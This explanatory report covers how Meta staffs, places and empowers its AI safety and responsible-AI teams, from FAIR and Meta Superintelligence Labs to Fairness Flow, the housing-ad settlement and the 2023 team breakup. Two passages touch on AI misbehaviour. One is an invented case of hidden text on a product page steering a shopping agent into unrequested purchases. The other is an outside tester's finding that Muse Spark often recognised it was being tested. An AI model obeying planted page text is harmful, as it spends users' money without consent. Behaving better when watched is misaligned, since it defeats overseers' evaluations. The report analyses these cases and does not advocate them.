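# Safety Work at Meta: Staffing, Placement and Authority

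## Background: Meta's AI organization and the safety work within it

Meta Platforms owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It also trains large AI models and builds them into those apps, which billions of people use. Some of its staff work on keeping the models from doing harm. They test models before release, train them to refuse certain requests, write rules for what is too dangerous to ship, and publish some of their findings. How much they can achieve depends a good deal on where they work in the company. Meta has often reorganized its AI groups, so this report introduces the groups first.

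### The AI groups

The oldest group in Meta's AI organization is FAIR (now short for Fundamental AI Research), a lab founded in 2013. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning, joined Meta that year, helped launch the lab and became the company's chief AI scientist in 2018, according to Urwin's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*. FAIR does long-term research, and Meta's *Celebrating 10 years of FAIR* (2023) describes publishing that research openly as central to the lab's history.

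A different part of the company developed AI products. In February 2023, a few months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced a new group for generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text and images. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who had come from Apple, was to lead it and report to Chris Cox, the chief product officer, according to Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products* (2023). The group began with dozens of employees from teams previously scattered around the company, according to Fortune (2023). Its job was different from FAIR's, because Zuckerberg wanted it to get AI into Meta's apps quickly.

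Meta had three main AI teams by the spring of 2025, according to Capital Brief: FAIR, a products group and a team working on the foundations of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the work a person can). On June 30, 2025, Zuckerberg put all of them into a new organization, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), and added a lab to build the next generation of models. "Superintelligence" loosely means AI far better than people at nearly everything. *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org* (Goldman, 2025) quotes at length the internal memo these details come from. To run MSL, Zuckerberg hired Alexandr Wang as Meta's first chief AI officer, in a $14.3 billion deal with Wang's data-labeling company, Scale AI. Nat Friedman, formerly chief executive of GitHub, joined to head AI products and applied research.

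The new arrangement lasted seven weeks. On August 19, 2025 Meta divided MSL into four teams, which Urwin lists:

- TBD Lab, under Wang, to develop the main language models
- FAIR, under Rob Fergus, for long-term research
- Products and Applied Research, under Friedman, to put models into apps
- MSL Infra, under Aparna Ramani, for the computing infrastructure

None of the four groups has safety in its name. MSL employs people to work on safety and alignment (making a model's goals and behavior match what its developers intend), but this outline doesn't show which of the four group heads they report to, if any.

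In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from MSL's FAIR, products and infrastructure teams, but none from TBD Lab. LeCun announced in November that he was leaving to found a startup. In March 2026 Meta created another group, for applied AI engineering, under Maher Saba. Saba reports to Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, so the group is outside Wang's organization, and it is building what an internal memo called a "data engine" for Meta's models (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Wang was still chief AI officer in October 2026, when *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) covered a podcast on which he and Zuckerberg described how MSL began.

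### Llama, Muse and open weights

Meta's models come in two families, Llama and Muse. The first LLaMA model came out in February 2023, days before Zuckerberg announced the generative AI group. The family continued through Llama 4, released in April 2025, which many reviewers panned. Muse, MSL's family, began with Muse Spark in April 2026.

Until then Meta was the big American company that gave its models away. A language model is mostly a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, learned during training. When a company releases open weights, other people can download those numbers, run the model on their own machines and train it further. People, including Zuckerberg, often call this "open source", though a license may still restrict how they use the model.

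The choice between an open and a closed release affects how much safety staff can do once a model is out. When Meta runs a model on its own servers, it can monitor how people use it, filter inputs and outputs, patch mistakes quickly, and switch the model off. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes product-level guardrails and automated systems that monitor live traffic, but neither applies to a downloaded copy. Anyone with the weights can also try to train out the model's refusals. Meta can't recall a file that thousands of people have saved, so mistakes in an open release are mostly permanent.

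But outside researchers can study an open model in ways they can't study one that runs only on a company's servers, and Meta says open releases help advance safety work across the field. In a 2024 post that Urwin quotes, Zuckerberg called open source "necessary for a positive AI future".

Zuckerberg's tone had changed a year later, when he wrote in Meta's letter *Personal Superintelligence*, dated July 30, 2025, that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta then released Muse Spark as a closed model, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) calls a pivot from the earlier strategy. Kahn points out that it was even less available than the paid models of Meta's rivals, since outside developers could reach it only through a private preview for selected partners.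 Urwin raises the suspicion that Meta saw more profit in keeping its models to itself. Safety concerns and profit would both be reasons to keep the model closed, so the closed release is weak evidence for either motive.

Meta also said in April that it hoped to open future versions, and it has partly done so. It announced Muse Spark 1.1 in July in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*. In August it released a small open model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). The larger step was Muse Spark Open, announced on October 15 in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). It has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time, and runs on two Apple desktop computers. Meta gave it extra safety training because the weights would be public. The license lets many developers use it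 for free but limits commercial use, hence the headline of Chen (2026), *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*.

Meta also has newer and more capable models than Muse Spark Open, which is version 1.2 of Muse Spark (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). By October Meta had moved on to version 1.3 (Wheatley, *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Three days before the open release, it had introduced its most capable models to date (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026), which it offers through its own API and its coding product. "Mostly closed" fairly describes Meta in late 2026 if it refers to the strongest models, though older and smaller ones may come with their weights.

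### Three kinds of safety work

"Safety" at Meta covers at least three jobs, and people who are good at one may know little about the others.

Responsible AI is work on properties of AI systems such as fairness, privacy and transparency. One example is checking whether a chatbot's answers lean toward one political side. Responsible AI was also the name of a Meta team, which the company broke up in November 2023. Integrity is Meta's word for limiting harmful content and conduct on its platforms, such as scams, hate speech and misinformation. This work is much older than Meta's chatbots but now includes them, for example by making sure that Instagram's assistant follows the same child safety rules as the rest of the app. Frontier safety concerns severe harms that the most capable models could cause or enable. A typical task is testing whether a model would help a person make a biological weapon,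 break into computer networks, or act on its own in ways its operators could not stop.

Meta did all three kinds of testing on Muse Spark and reported them together in its April 2026 post on scaling and testing. The tests covered ideological balance, the long-standing policies on violence and child safety, and frontier safety (chemical and biological threats, cybersecurity and loss of control). Kahn's account gives one figure from this work, which comes from the frontier safety testing. On a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), Muse Spark refused 98% of the requests that the benchmark's designers thought could help someone develop a bioweapon.

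That number doesn't measure whether the model is fair or whether it would help a scammer write to pensioners. Likewise, a company could double its safety staff by hiring content moderators and still have nobody who can test for weapons misuse.

### Staffing, placement and authority

Knowing that Meta has a team for some risk settles very little. It helps to ask about three things separately.

Staffing means how many people do the work and what skills they have, and placement means whom they report to. A team is embedded if it reports to the person who runs the product or model it assesses. An embedded team tends to hear about problems early, but its boss usually wants the product or model to launch.

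Authority is what the team may decide, and it comes in three grades. Advisers give an opinion that someone else is free to ignore. Approvers must sign off before a launch can go ahead, so it waits if they are unavailable. People with a veto can stop a launch, but it proceeds if they do nothing. The difference between approval and veto matters when reviewers are busy. If three reviewers have forty launches a week to check, launches that need sign-off will queue, whereas under a veto some will go ahead unreviewed. It also matters who can overrule the reviewers. If an executive can reverse a veto the same afternoon, the reviewers are effectively advisers.

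In an invented example, Meta is about to release a shopping agent that browses stores and pays from the user's account. Forty testers, including security engineers and fraud specialists, find that a dishonest seller can hide text in a product page to make the agent buy things the user didn't ask for. The trick works about 3% of the time. The testers report to the head of the shopping product, who has promised a June launch. They write a memo recommending a two-month delay. Their boss reads it, adds a warning screen and launches in June. The team was staffed well enough to find the flaw, but it reported to the person with the most to lose from a delay, and it could only advise.

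In another case, two lawyers in the legal department review the same agent. They report to the general counsel, who has no stake in the June date, and the agent cannot ship without their signatures. Neither can program. They follow a checklist that a colleague wrote for an older product, find no item about hidden text, and sign. The users still lose their money, even though the reviewers have full authority to block the release and are well placed in the company.

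### Where the evidence comes from

Meta's own documents are the best source for its official rules. In the April 2026 post, for instance, Meta says it will deploy models only when they meet the standards of the Framework, its written policy on catastrophic risk. Meta also says there that "our teams" design the principles that guide the model's behavior, but not how many people are on those teams or whom they report to. The post is therefore a good source on what Meta tests for but of little use on staffing and placement.

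Outsiders depend heavily on leaks to learn about reporting lines. A leaked memo by Zuckerberg is about the best evidence available. Accounts from unnamed insiders are weaker evidence, but they are sometimes right. Huang, in *Meta Plans Fourth Restructuring of AI Efforts in Six Months*, relied on three people familiar with the matter to report that MSL would split into four groups, which it later did.

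Job listings give limited but fairly reliable evidence. Meta's engineering site has listed a post for an AI research scientist under "FAIR, MSL", which confirms that FAIR, the older lab, belongs to MSL, the new organization. The site also listed a post for a research engineer in "AI Safety Systems and Guardrails", but the listing doesn't show whether Meta filled it or how many colleagues the engineer would have.

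Technical reports contain the test results. Since April 2026 Meta has promised a Safety & Preparedness Report (a preparedness report) for its most advanced models, covering its risk assessments, its reasons for release and the limitations it is still working on. It's worth checking which version of a model the results describe, because a safety result is uninformative if the tested model isn't the one people get. Kahn recalls that Meta published scores for Llama 4 and later admitted it had raised them by using specialized, unreleased versions of the model, though those scores measured ability, not safety.

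Outside testers and raters provide a partial check on Meta. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, found that Muse Spark had the highest rate of "evaluation awareness" it had seen in any model, meaning that Muse Spark often recognized that it was being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave better during it than afterward. Meta investigated, found early signs of an effect on a small subset of its alignment tests, and concluded that this was "not a blocking concern for release". Kahn doesn't name who made that decision or say whether anyone on the safety side could have decided differently. Other organizations grade AI companies on safety, but they rely largely on what the companies publish, so a company can get a low grade because its practices are bad or because it discloses little about them.

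The number of safety staff is the hardest thing to establish. Fortune (2025) describes Wang's operation as having thousands of people, but that includes everyone who builds models and products. Public information about the safety staff tends to concern arrivals and departures. In June 2026 Meta hired employees of Virtue AI, a safety startup that had worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and the US standards agency NIST, but four months later it was letting them go. In *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, Gold (2026) reports that a spokesperson, Andy Stone, blamed clashing working styles and said that MSL remained focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk.

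## What Facebook's Responsible AI team could and could not work on

A team's mandate is the set of problems it may study and the systems it may change. Even a team with adequate staffing, placement and authority can have too narrow a mandate if other teams control the harmful systems. Facebook's Responsible AI team is a useful example because its focus narrowed as its budget grew. The company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, later had to do some similar fairness work under a court order, which allows a comparison with the team's work.

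### From SAIL to Responsible AI

Outsiders know the team's early years mainly through Hao's *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (2021), an investigation for MIT Technology Review. In March 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had taken the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Mike Schroepfer, then chief technology officer, asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela to start a team that would examine how the company's algorithms affected society. The team began that April with five people and called itself the Society and AI Lab (SAIL). In 2020 it merged with a data privacy team to form Responsible AI.

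Quiñonero knew the algorithms well. He joined Facebook in 2012 to improve ad targeting, then led the group that built AI into the company's products. Some of the group's models ranked posts by predicting what each user would like or share. Engineers tested each new model on a small fraction of users and discarded it if it reduced engagement (likes, comments, shares and so on) too much.

At first, SAIL could work on almost anything to do with AI and society. One early proposal was to detect comments expressing extreme views and hide them by default, with an option to reveal them. Members expected to begin by writing guidelines for product teams. They hoped SAIL would eventually evaluate AI projects across the company and stop those that broke the guidelines. But former employees told Hao that it was hard to get money or support for work that didn't help Facebook grow, and many of the team's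 ideas stayed theoretical.

In late August 2018, Donald Trump and other Republicans accused Facebook, Google and Twitter of bias against conservatives. Zuckerberg met Quiñonero on September 20, for the first time since SAIL's creation, and wanted to know how to remove bias from the models that moderate content. Bias became the team's top priority, and the team got more money and people.

### Hao's case and Facebook's reply

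Hao's investigation took nine months, according to VentureBeat's *AI Weekly*. Facebook's communications staff had offered Hao access, and Hao interviewed Quiñonero repeatedly, along with executives and current and former employees, many of them anonymous. Hao concluded that the team had made no progress against misinformation and hate speech because it had never made them its main focus, and that company leaders had steered it toward work on bias to protect growth.

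Two Facebook spokespeople gave Hao a full list of the company's other integrity initiatives, and Hao confirmed that no team on it had a mandate to change the recommendation systems in ways that might limit misinformation. Quiñonero said this work was other teams' job and that it was "not feasible" for his own team to study everything. A spokesperson said that Facebook spread the work among teams with expertise in their own parts of the platform. That could be sensible, but Schroepfer had earlier told Hao that a dedicated central team was "best practice" for an important and poorly defined problem.

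There is more dispute about how much harm the ranking did. According to a 2016 internal presentation that Hao cites, first reported by the Wall Street Journal, Facebook's recommendation tools accounted for 64% of all joins to extremist groups. A task force that Chris Cox formed in 2017 found that maximizing engagement correlated with political polarization, and that reducing polarization would lower engagement. Facebook did not adopt most of its proposals, and the task force disbanded. A former researcher told Hao of "study after study" with similar results.

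On the day Hao's article appeared, Cox presented employees with a memo arguing that research generally didn't support the claim that Facebook polarizes societies. BuzzFeed News obtained the memo and reported that it left out recent data from the company's own researchers. Daniel Kreiss, who studies technology and politics at the University of North Carolina, thought the memo broadly matched the published literature but didn't get Facebook "entirely off the hook". The 64% figure is good evidence that Facebook's tools led people into extremist groups, but it's much weaker evidence about whether Facebook polarized a whole country, because that also depends on cable news, party politics and many other things.

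Hao's account of the motive is the least certain part of her reporting. It is plausible, because the meeting with Zuckerberg came three weeks after Trump's complaints and Schroepfer expected Congress to regulate algorithmic discrimination. But Rachad Alao, the manager Hao quotes on how hard leaders pushed the bias work, joined seven months after that meeting. Facebook denied the motive, and a spokesperson said the company built the team "because it was the right thing to do".

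In Facebook's official response, Schroepfer called the core narrative incorrect but, according to VentureBeat, did not try to dispute the reported facts. LeCun said there were factual errors. Hao and an editor reviewed those claims and found none, although the magazine did correct a line about an executive's use of the team's software. In its summary, *Social Engagement vs. Social Good*, DeepLearning.AI objects that Hao made little mention of Facebook's work against hate speech, noting that AI flagged about 95% of the hate speech the company removed in one quarter of 2020. That figure doesn't measure how much hate speech stayed up or how far the ranking models had spread it.

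### How Fairness Flow compares groups

The team's main product was Fairness Flow, a tool for checking whether a model works worse for some groups of people. Isabel Kloumann, a founding member, brought an early version to SAIL. Facebook showed the tool publicly in May 2018, after trying it on its job recommendation algorithm, but didn't say whether it had found any bias there, according to Quartz's *Facebook says it has a tool to detect bias*.

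Facebook described how the tool works in *How we're using Fairness Flow to help build AI that works better* (2021), published less than three weeks after Hao's article. An engineer supplies a model's predictions, the correct answers (called labels), the group each example belongs to (such as an age band or gender), and weights to correct for uneven sampling. The software splits the examples by group and checks whether each group has enough of them, how accurately the model classifies or ranks them, and whether the model systematically over- or underpredicts for any group. It then produces a report with measures of statistical confidence and a guide to interpreting the results.

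The tool can also check human labelers. It compares their decisions with those of experts and calculates two error rates for each group. For a rule against bullying, the false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that labelers mark as bullying, and the false negative rate is the share of bullying posts that they miss.

It would be natural to call a system fair when these rates are equal across groups. Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness On The Ground*, argue against making that the default. Quiñonero and Kloumann are among the authors, and although the paper doesn't name Fairness Flow, it sets out the reasoning behind the same kind of measurement. (Hao said Facebook had timed the paper to coincide with the magazine article, according to The Next Web's *Facebook AI boss Yann LeCun goes off in Twitter rant* (2021).)

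Their example is a doctor deciding which patients should get chemotherapy. The doctor can sort patients by risk but can't tell who has cancer.

| Chance of cancer | Women with cancer | Men with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 16% | 1 of 6 | 2 of 12 |
| 25% | 2 of 8 | 1 of 4 |
| 50% | 5 of 10 | 3 of 6 |

Suppose a missed cancer is four times as bad as needless chemotherapy. If a patient's chance of cancer is p, the expected harm is 1 − p with treatment and 4p without it. Treatment is better when p is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. In general, if a false negative is c times as bad as a false positive, the best threshold is 1/(1 + c), whatever the patient's sex.

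The doctor therefore treats everyone in the bottom two rows. This misses 2 of the 9 cancers among women (22%) and 3 of the 7 among men (43%), which looks unfair to men. To narrow the gap by treating more men, the doctor would have to treat the 16% row too, which would catch two more cancers but give ten healthy men chemotherapy. Because a missed cancer counts as four times as harmful as unnecessary chemotherapy, this would avoid 8 units of harm and cause 10, so the men would be worse off even though the error rates would be closer.

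Bakalar and colleagues compare what they call implied thresholds across groups. An implied threshold is how likely a borderline case has to be a true positive before the system acts. For a model that deletes bullying, they look at each group's posts that score near the cutoff and estimate what share are bullying. If the share were 80% for one group and 60% for another, the model would be deleting the second group's posts on weaker evidence. That would be a fairness problem unless someone had deliberately decided that errors affecting the two groups should be weighted differently.

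Human labelers don't produce scores, so the method has to work backward from their error rates. It uses signal detection theory, a model from psychology in which a person accumulates evidence and says "yes" once it passes a cutoff, t. The theory also gives a measure of how easy the cases are to tell apart, written d′. With FPR and FNR for the two error rates, and Φ⁻¹ for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve:

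t = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR)

d′ = t − Φ⁻¹(FNR)

Suppose labelers wrongly flag 10% of group A's harmless posts and miss 20% of its bullying posts, while for group B they wrongly flag 20% and miss 10%. Then d′ is 2.12 for both groups, so their posts are equally hard to judge. But t is 1.28 for A and only 0.84 for B, so the labelers are stricter with B. If half the posts in each sample are bullying, they flag a post from B once it is about 39% likely to be bullying, and a post from A only once it is about 61% likely.

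Raw error rates can also mislead because easy cases affect them. A group that posts many birthday greetings will have a low false positive rate, since nobody mistakes those for bullying. If Facebook promised every group the same false negative rate, bad actors could flood the site with obvious harassment. The system would catch it all, their group's false negative rate would fall, and Facebook would have to let more of their other harassment through to equalize the rates.

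### Optional advice

Product teams didn't have to use any of this. Facebook described Fairness Flow as "currently optional" in March 2021 and said it aimed to require comprehensive fairness assessments over time. Instagram's equity team wanted every Instagram model to have a document including a bias assessment by the end of 2022. But Hao found that no team working directly on the news feed, ads or other products had to test for fairness, and that pay incentives still depended on engagement and growth. In 2020, a civil rights audit commissioned by Facebook had recommended regular, mandatory testing.

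Outside researchers were unimpressed with the tool. Os Keyes of the University of Washington called it "a very standard process" in VentureBeat's *AI experts warn Facebook's anti-bias tool is completely insufficient*. Mike Cook of Queen Mary University of London objected that it accepts whatever pattern it finds in the supposedly correct answers, so an ad system could show technology jobs mostly to men because mostly men click on them. The paper partly concedes this real limit. It treats the rules and the product's goals as separate fairness questions that comparing thresholds can't answer, so someone with power over the product has to answer them.

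In a case study on detecting misinformation, Facebook's Responsible AI team advised that a fair model should flag more conservative posts if conservatives post more misinformation, and more liberal posts if liberals do. According to Hao, members of the policy department under Joel Kaplan took fairness to mean that a model should not affect conservatives more than liberals, and stopped models that did. A former researcher told Hao that the policy team once blocked a medical misinformation detector because it had noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns.

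The story about the detector comes from one unnamed person, and many of the incidents happened before Facebook adopted Fairness Flow. Kaplan's spokesperson denied that there was a pattern and declined to discuss the retraining of misinformation models on the record. If the account is right, the policy staff could in practice block models and used that power to enforce a definition of fairness rejected by the company's fairness experts, who could only publish guidelines.

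The team produced useful work within its limits. Meta's *Responsible AI* page lists its five "pillars": privacy and security, fairness, reliable and safe performance, transparency and user control, and accountability. Meta (2023) reviewed the previous year's work, when Esteban Arcaute was the team's director. Meta had already released Casual Conversations, a set of more than 45,000 videos for testing whether vision and audio models work across ages, genders and skin tones, and was preparing a second version. It had also prototyped system cards, which explain to outsiders how a whole AI system works. On ranking, the review describes new buttons that let users ask for more or less of some kind of post, but it doesn't mention polarization or misinformation.

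### The Variance Reduction System

Housing ads went differently because the US Fair Housing Act bans discrimination by race, sex and several other characteristics. The US housing department filed a complaint against Facebook in August 2018 and a formal charge in March 2019. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued, alleging among other things that Meta's delivery algorithms used protected characteristics to help decide who saw a housing ad. Advertisers choose an audience, but the algorithms choose who within it gets the ad, so the group that sees it can still be skewed even if the advertiser's choice was neutral. Meta settled without admitting liability.

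The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to build a Variance Reduction System, which compares a housing ad's actual audience, the people who saw it, with its eligible audience. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the last 30 days, with heavier users counting for more. The variance is the difference in the two audiences' makeup. Meta calculates it using earth mover's distance, which measures how much of one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience and 62% of the actual audience, the variance for sex is 12%.

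While an ad runs, the system repeatedly measures the ad's audience and adjusts delivery when the variance is wide. It learns which adjustments work through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. It receives only totals, never an individual's sex or race. Users report their own sex, while Meta estimates race and ethnicity with a statistical method based on surnames and where people live.

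The two sides agreed on targets in January 2023, which the Justice Department (2023) set out in a letter to the judge. For housing ads shown more than 1,000 times, these are the shares that had to come within each limit:

| Deadline | Sex, variance ≤10% | Sex, variance ≤5% | Race, variance ≤10% | Race, variance ≤5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 30, 2023 | 82.6% | 73.2% | 72.2% | 54.3% |
| August 31, 2023 | 87.2% | 79.1% | 76.1% | 57.5% |
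| December 31, 2023 | 91.7% | 84.5% | 81.0% | 61.0% |

Slightly lower targets applied to the wider set of ads shown at least 300 times. Even under the final targets, nearly a fifth of the more widely shown ads could still miss the 10% limit for race.

Meta had to report its results every four months to the government and an independent reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse. Meta paid the reviewer, but the government could reject Meta's candidate, and a judge would settle disputes about what data the reviewer needed. In one period, Guidehouse confirmed Meta's report that 81.3% of ads shown at least 300 times met the 10% limit for race, against a target of 80.1%.

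That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Guidehouse depended on totals that Meta supplied for the real ads. Guidehouse checked Meta's sampling, race estimates and arithmetic, and could test whether Meta's method worked as described, but it noted that it had no disaggregated data from the period. It supplemented its analysis with a synthetic dataset that imitated ten days of ad delivery.

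### What the legal duty added

The settlement extended fairness work to Meta's ad delivery system, which the Responsible AI team could only advise on. Meta had to change how it delivered ads by a fixed date and amount. If it missed the targets twice in a row, the government could start a dispute process that led back to court. The civil penalty was $115,054, the legal maximum but a trivial sum for Meta, so the pressure came from the threat of a trial and then from the judge's supervision.

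The settlement also took the choice of fairness definition away from Facebook by writing one into a formula. In internal debates, policy staff and fairness researchers could each hold to their own idea of fairness. Matching the people who see an ad to the people eligible to see it is close to the kind of statistical parity that Bakalar and colleagues rejected for content moderation. The two positions are consistent, because an ad for an apartment is an opportunity and deleting a post is a penalty.

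The internal work still mattered, because the new system depended on a privacy-protecting method of estimating race that Meta had announced in 2021, before the settlement.

The duty was narrow. It covered housing ads and required Meta to measure only sex and estimated race or ethnicity, though Meta planned to extend the system to job and credit ads. The Fair Housing Act gave nobody a claim over how the news feed ranked political posts, so it did not help with the problem Hao thought most important. It also took more than four years to get from the first complaint to the agreed targets.

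Meta could not drop the work on its own because it needed the court's approval to end the settlement early. It did not need that approval to break up the Responsible AI team in 2023. In *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* (2026), Roy Austin, who was Meta's vice president of civil rights until March 2025, describes most of the company's responsible technology teams as gone. Guidehouse was still issuing reports in December 2024, according to the Justice Department's web page on the case. The settlement's term ran until June 27, 2026.

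## The 2023 breakup and the choice between central and embedded teams

Meta had two central teams that advised the rest of the company on the harm its products might do, and it dissolved both within fourteen months. Each time, it said the work would continue in other teams. There is a serious case for organizing safety work that way. Microsoft made a similar move in early 2023, and its reasons are easier to see than Meta's because someone leaked a recording of one of the meetings.

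### From reorganization to breakup

The changes began in June 2022, when Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, announced in a post that Meta was breaking up its central AI organization and giving most of its systems to the product groups (Meta, 2022). He said centralization had made it hard to build AI deeply into products. Responsible AI went to a team called Social Impact instead of a product group. Jerome Pesenti, who had run the central organization and planned the change, left Meta that month.

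Responsible Innovation was a separate team with a similar name. *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022) reports that Margaret Stewart, a vice president, set it up in 2018 to help product teams spot potential harms to society. It had about two dozen engineers, ethics specialists and others. PC Gamer's *Meta axes internal team responsible for asking are we the baddies* repeats a Wall Street Journal example of its work, in which the team advised Facebook Dating not to let users filter people by race.

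The Journal reported the team's closure in September 2022. Meta's revenue had just fallen for the first time since the company went public, and Zuckerberg had said in July that teams would shrink. Meta planned to reassign most of the members but did not guarantee all of them a job. According to Tech Newsday's *Meta Dissolves its “Responsible Innovation Team”* (2022), a spokesperson argued that teams working on specific issues would make better use of the money. CNET's *Meta Disbands Team Studying Potential Negative Impacts of Facebook, Instagram* quotes spokesman Eric Porterfield as calling the work "more of a priority than ever, not less".

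Responsible AI lasted a little over a year longer, but in a weakened state. The team had 30 people in 2020, grew to nearly 40 and then fell to an estimated 25, according to Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*, which summarizes a Business Insider report. IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*, also citing Business Insider, says layoffs in 2023 had left "a shell of a team". The job had also changed, and one insider described it as making sure "we don't break any laws or get sued again". Pesenti said this turn toward compliance began in 2022 under Esteban Arcaute, and thought it reasonable. Meta had just settled the housing case.

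Meta continued to support the team publicly. In March 2023, Arcaute called responsible AI a continuing priority in a statement to Bove (2023) for *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*. That October, about four weeks before it broke up the team, Meta (2023) told the British government ahead of its AI Safety Summit that "we continue to invest in our Responsible AI Team".

The Information first reported the breakup, citing an internal post. In the post, Meta assigned most of the staff to the generative AI team and the rest to the AI infrastructure unit, according to The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure*. Meta confirmed this on Saturday, November 18, in an emailed statement quoted in Reuters' *Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team* (2023). It wanted the staff closer to the development of its core products and technologies.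 Spokesperson Jon Carvill said they would "continue to support relevant cross-Meta efforts on responsible AI development and use", and that the changes would help Meta "better scale to meet our future needs".

### What Meta confirmed and what people inferred

Meta confirmed the two destinations, but the numbers are much less certain. Business Insider estimated that the team had 25 people some months before the breakup, and most readers see that figure in a Benzinga summary produced partly with AI tools. Nobody published a headcount for November. If the team still had 25 people, "most" could mean anything from 13 to 24 of them.

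Meta also didn't say whom the staff would report to or whether they would still spend their time on safety. Most of them joined a product group whose job was to get AI into Meta's apps quickly.

Explanations for why Meta broke up the team are guesswork. In TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*, Michael Bennett of Northeastern University suggests that the team may not have contributed enough to revenue, or that Meta expected new laws and wanted compliance staff more than in-house ethics advice. Nikhil Lai of the research firm Forrester attributes the breakup to Meta's cost-cutting "year of efficiency". All of these explanations are plausible. Meta did not answer TechTarget's request for comment.

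Some coverage also overstated the team's power. IBTimes UK describes the team as having regulated the safety of Meta's AI, but its fairness tool was optional and, according to Business Insider, its projects had to go through long negotiations before anything happened. Its members were advisers whose approval was never required, so the breakup did not remove an approval step.

### The case for embedding

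The argument runs like this:

1. Safety staff need to see a product early, while changing it is still cheap.
2. They need enough engineering skill, and enough knowledge of the particular system, to fix what they find.
3. They need a share in decisions about the product.
4. Working inside the product team gives them all three.

Microsoft's ethics and society team had roughly 30 people in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, the corporate vice president of AI, told the team that pressure from the chief executive and the chief technology officer to get OpenAI's models to customers was "very very high". He also said the team was not going away but "evolving", with more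 of its energy going into individual product teams. On March 6, 2023 Microsoft eliminated the rest of the team.

Early access matters, and a small central team will struggle to get it everywhere. Two dozen people can't attend every planning meeting for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, but they can attend some. Responsible Innovation advised Facebook Dating on a specific feature, and Microsoft's team tested Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and warned about it in a memo. Embedding wouldn't solve the shortage of people, because if Meta spread 25 specialists over its product teams, most of those teams would still have nobody.

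The argument about skill is stronger, especially for generative AI. Much of what a chatbot will or won't do comes from fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples. In its submission to the British government, Meta described fine-tuning Llama 2 for safety. Members of the group that trains the model can change those examples, while outsiders can only report problems. Kashyap Kompella of the analyst firm RPA2AI Research told TechTarget that ethics staff and engineers would both gain from understanding each other's methods and constraints. Both of Meta's central teams had engineers, as did Microsoft's, but they would have lacked daily contact with one particular system.

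The argument is weakest on the share in decisions. Microsoft's researchers had found that a prompt with just an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, produced images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own. They proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for artists' work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in a few countries. Microsoft says it modified the tool to address the concerns in the memo. By the employees' account, the team had the access and the skill but no power to make Microsoft adopt its proposals.

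The same people might have done better inside the Bing team, since a colleague's objection is harder to ignore than a memo from another department. But their boss would have been under the same pressure to ship. In NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025), Zvika Krieger, who directed responsible innovation at Meta until 2022, says most product managers and engineers there are not privacy experts, and that the company neither judges them mainly on privacy nor gives them a reason to put it first. NPR adds that Meta evaluates product teams partly on how fast they launch. Embedding a specialist in a product team addresses the lack of expertise but leaves these incentives in place. It may also subject the specialist to them, since the specialist's pay and promotion now depend on the team's manager.

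So embedding puts safety staff close to the people who make decisions, but whether they have any say in those decisions depends on rules that Meta did not mention in its 2023 statement.

### The case for a central team

Defenders of central teams start from a different worry, which is that people won't judge a product honestly if their own boss needs it to launch. Their argument also has three requirements:

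1. Assessors need a manager who does not own the launch date.
2. The company needs a common standard, so that "safe" means the same thing in every product.
3. Safety work needs a visible budget, so that people notice when it shrinks.

One argument for a separate, central team is that it gives safety assessors an independent manager. The Microsoft case doesn't clearly support either side. The ethics and society team was central, in that it served many products, but it was not independent. It sat within Microsoft's AI organization, and the executive who relayed the pressure to ship also told its members that their jobs were gone. Responsible AI at Meta was probably more independent after it joined Social Impact in 2022, further from the product groups, but it still shrank. An independent manager can protect an assessor's honesty, but is little help if executives higher up decide to spend less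 on assessment.

The need for a common standard is easier to defend. *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*, a DeepLearning.AI comment on the 2022 reorganization, notes that a central team makes it easier to set standards and share lessons when a technology is new. Chatbots were new to Meta in 2023. Someone also has to interpret the standards. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's principles, but a former employee told Platformer that product staff would read them and say, "I don't know how this applies." A separate ethics and society team had the job of showing them how to apply the principles.

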